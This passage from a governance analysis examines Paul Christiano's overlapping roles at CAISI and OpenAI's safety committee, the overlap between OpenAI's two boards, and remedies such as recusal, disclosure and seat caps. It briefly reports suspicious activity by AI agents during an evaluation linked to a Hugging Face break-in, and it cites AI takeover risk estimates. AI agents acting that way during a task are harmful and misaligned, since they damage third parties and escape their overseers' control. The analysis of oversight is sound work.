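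CAISI tests models from OpenAI and its competitors, and the SSC can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, perhaps because of something CAISI found. Christiano votes at the SSC but only advises at CAISI. On the first two questions, the bodies' roles make the conflict serious, though his lack of a vote at CAISI reduces it.

Christiano's interests and obligations are partly public. In the comments on *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*, a LessWrong post, he wrote that he had no OpenAI equity when he joined the government in 2024 and has none now. If he is still a government employee, though, section 208 attributes the Foundation's interests to him, including its stake in the Group.

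Christiano also confirmed in those comments that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, and wrote that he had not discussed it publicly before. Another commenter had described the agreement as including a promise not to disparage OpenAI and wider limits on interfering with its business, but Christiano disagreed with the legal analysis behind that description. In May 2024, OpenAI said it was releasing most former employees from their non-disparagement promises. Christiano had started his government job in April, so he may briefly have worked on testing AI models while bound not to criticise one of their developers. Neither a roster nor a list of shareholdings would reveal an obligation like this.

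Both jobs give him access to confidential information. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without authorisation, so he can't tell the SSC what he learned from testing a competitor's unreleased model. What he learns at OpenAI about its models could be useful to CAISI, but his recusal from OpenAI matters should keep him from using it there.

The recusal covers "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations" (OpenAI Foundation). Including every evaluation makes sense, because a harsh report on a competitor's model could help OpenAI. But it excludes him from much of CAISI's main work and leaves him mostly standards and research.

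Even that work could create a conflict, because a standard for testing advanced models would affect OpenAI along with everyone else. The announcement doesn't explain whether "OpenAI-related" covers only matters specifically about the company, which would let Christiano help write rules that OpenAI would follow, or anything that affects the company, which would leave him very little to do at CAISI.

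It also describes only what he will do as a government adviser, not any recusal at OpenAI. If CAISI reported a problem with an OpenAI model, he could apparently help the SSC decide how to respond.

#### Does the dual role help or harm oversight?

There are clear reasons to think the appointment strengthens the SSC. Christiano adds a second AI researcher to a committee that previously had only one, Zico Kolter, and he has experience of government testing. He also disagrees with the industry in public. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI developers, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

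CAISI, however, loses one of its most experienced people from model evaluations and has little money to replace him. OpenAI's rivals might also become more reluctant to show CAISI their unreleased models, even if Christiano never saw the results. Financial News reports a broader suspicion that AI companies hire officials and academics to influence regulation.

Both arguments can be right. But the SSC would keep nearly all the benefit if Christiano left CAISI, because he would bring the same expertise. Most of the harm from his holding both jobs falls on CAISI, through suspicion and reduced usefulness. Unless his remaining work on standards is especially valuable, leaving CAISI would be better than relying on recusal. If he has already left, the analyst should record an ended interlock and ask what restrictions still apply to him as a former official.

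### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's two boards raise a different problem, because most of the overseers also direct the company they oversee. The attorneys general of California and Delaware each set a limit on this overlap in October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises that state's terms.

| | California | Delaware |
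|---|---|---|
| Directors who must sit only on the Foundation's board | The SSC's chair and at least one other "current" director | At least two, including the SSC's chair |
| Deadline | One year after the restructuring | One year after the restructuring |
| Does Christiano's appointment comply? | Depends on the meaning of "current" | Yes |

Not For Private Gain criticised OpenAI in September 2026 for not naming a second Foundation-only director after ten months. It listed compliance as "to be determined" because the deadline was not until late October. Christiano joined about seven weeks before the deadline.

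Under Delaware's wording, Christiano and Kolter count as two Foundation-only directors. Their observer roles at the Group shouldn't disqualify them, because both states treated Kolter as a Foundation-only director despite his observer role.

California's wording is less clear. If "current" means a director when the memorandum was signed in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count, and one of the directors who then sat on both boards should have left the Group's. If it means anyone on the Foundation's board at the deadline, he counts. OpenAI's promise that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone fits the first reading.

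OpenAI's critics, however, seem to accept the broader reading. Not For Private Gain omits the word "current" when describing the rule. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades OpenAI's first year under the agreement, concludes that Christiano's appointment met the minimum requirement "but not the intent".

The difference matters most for the SSC, where three members, still a majority, vote on the Group's board. If one of them had given up that vote, as the narrower reading would have allowed, board voters would have become a minority on the SSC.

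A mistake about his seat would change the answer under both texts. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, but the Foundation's announcement says he is only an observer on the Group's board. If he had become a voting director of the Group, his appointment would have met neither state's terms.

The position appears not to have changed since. *OpenAI Report Card*, written a year after the agreement, still counts two Foundation-only directors out of 11. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) described Christiano on 17 November as a member of the Foundation's board and its safety committee.

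#### How serious is the boards' conflict?

Both boards must put OpenAI's mission first on safety decisions, so a person who sits on both should in theory reach the same conclusion at each. But OpenAI has not published how it defines "safety and security". If directors treated a decision as commercial rather than as a safety matter, they could consider investors' interests.

On other questions, the boards can want different things. If they disagree about how much staff and support the Group owes the Foundation, the California Attorney General's memorandum gives the decision to the Foundation's board. This formally favours the Foundation, but nine of the 11 people who would decide also direct the Group, which would bear the cost.

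Directors' outside investments add to the problem. *OpenAI Report Card*, citing evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reports that Sam Altman and Adam D'Angelo held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the memorandum. D'Angelo sits on the SSC. Although buying chips isn't a safety decision, the committee could reduce OpenAI's need for chips if it delayed models often enough.

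Recusal would not work here. If every director who sits on both boards withdrew from dealings between the Foundation and the Group, the Foundation would have two directors left to handle them and the Group would have none.

The memorandum relies partly on training instead. Directors who sit on both boards must take an annual course on their duties to each, meant to ensure that they put the mission ahead of private interests. The Group's chief compliance officer teaches it with outside lawyers. Training may help directors recognise a conflict, but it gives them no reason to resist their own financial interests, and the compliance officer works for the company they are supposed to control.

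Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose how directors had handled their dual loyalties, including any actual conflicts and what they decided. It also asked whether the Foundation's board had its own lawyers. The answers would be more useful than a count of overlapping directors, because they would show what the directors did when the two organisations' interests diverged.

### The case for keeping some overlap

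Large overlaps are common within corporate groups, as the lawyer Tyler Whitmer explained in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast interview. Whitmer co-wrote Not For Private Gain's report and criticizes the restructuring, but he thought the overlap could reduce friction because the same people would make a decision for the Foundation and carry it out at the Group. He thought the arrangement could work if directors took their duty to humanity seriously, though he would have preferred most directors to sit on only one board.

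Scarce expertise justifies overlap among advisers and committee members better than it does among most of OpenAI's directors. Few people can judge whether a safety test of an advanced model is sound, but many more can oversee a company's finances, so OpenAI could find different bankers and executives for each of its two boards.

Overlap can also give overseers better information, but they don't need a vote to get it. Kolter has access to the Group's meetings and papers only as an observer, and the SSC's other members could have the same access.

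Sharing directors also does not guarantee that information reaches the people who need it. Weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, its staff had linked suspicious activity by AI agents to the same evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. Three SSC members sat on the Group's board at the time, and Kolter could attend its meetings. Not For Private Gain could not determine whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures.

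#### Can a critic on the inside stay critical?

Another argument for overlap is that a critic with a seat can challenge decisions before they are made. Co-option theory predicts that the critic will instead gradually become less outspoken. Christiano's first months are a small test of these two views.

When he joined in September, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year at about 4 percent. In November, he told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also said developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security, which he thought would take at least months. According to Constantin, he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

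These statements don't suggest that OpenAI has silenced him, although two months is a short time. Some commenters on LessWrong understood that he had softened his tone because he was a director, while one thought his statement was still stark compared with his earlier writing. Another gave up membership of Constellation, an AI safety community in which Christiano is influential, in protest at his decision, arguing that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers to act with less integrity.

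Someone else in the discussion suggested that some researchers could join powerful institutions and give up speaking freely, while others stayed outside. This would work only if enough respected researchers stayed outside and the insiders changed decisions that outsiders could not.

The SSC's record gives some reason to think it can delay models. Kolter testified that nobody had pushed back against its two formal requests for delays, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. But that was before Christiano joined. To show that he has made a difference, an analyst would need to find a later decision whose outcome he changed.

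### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Christiano's two roles | OpenAI's two boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some privacy and staff time | Would clarify whether he still advises CAISI and on what | Would reveal which conflicts arose and who withdrew |
| Recusal | Lost expertise | Protects test results, but leaves him less to do | Leaves too few directors to decide |
| Cap on shared seats | Recruiting new members | Would require him to choose one role | Could put directors with votes at both in the minority |
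| Cooling-off period | Slower or failed recruitment | Would have delayed his move to OpenAI | Does nothing about existing overlap |
| Separate staff | Salaries | Little effect | Would give the SSC its own source of analysis |

Disclosure is usually the easiest remedy, but it can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the people they advised didn't correct for it enough. Oversight bodies should therefore publish conflicts so that others can act on them, but shouldn't assume that publishing them solves the problem.

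Whitmer described disclosure, followed by recusal where necessary, as the traditional way to handle directors' conflicts, but thought it was probably not enough for OpenAI. Recusal works best when a conflict affects a few identifiable decisions. The body should publish what a recusal covers and how often members withdraw, since a promise to stay out of "related matters" can mean almost anything.

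A cap on shared directors can be modest. Directors with votes on both boards would become a minority on the SSC if one of the three left either the committee or the Group's board. They would become a minority of the Foundation's 11 directors if four of the nine gave up their Group seats. Whitmer suggested an overlap of about two people, which would require seven to give up their Group seats and the Group to replace most of its board.

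Cooling-off periods suit people who change jobs rather than hold two at once. US law already restricts some former officials from lobbying their old agencies for a year or more, but it usually lets them take the new job. A long ban on joining a developer would make their confidential knowledge less valuable, but it would discourage experts from entering government. A better compromise would be to let officials join a developer but bar them for a year from working there on matters involving their former agency.

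Separate staff would help the SSC most, at a modest cost. Ten specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $10 million a year, which equals CAISI's annual budget but is only about 0.005 percent of the value of the Foundation's stake in the Group. The Foundation should hire and pay them itself rather than borrow the Group's employees, as the memorandum allows, because borrowed analysts would later return to work for the people whose models they had reviewed.
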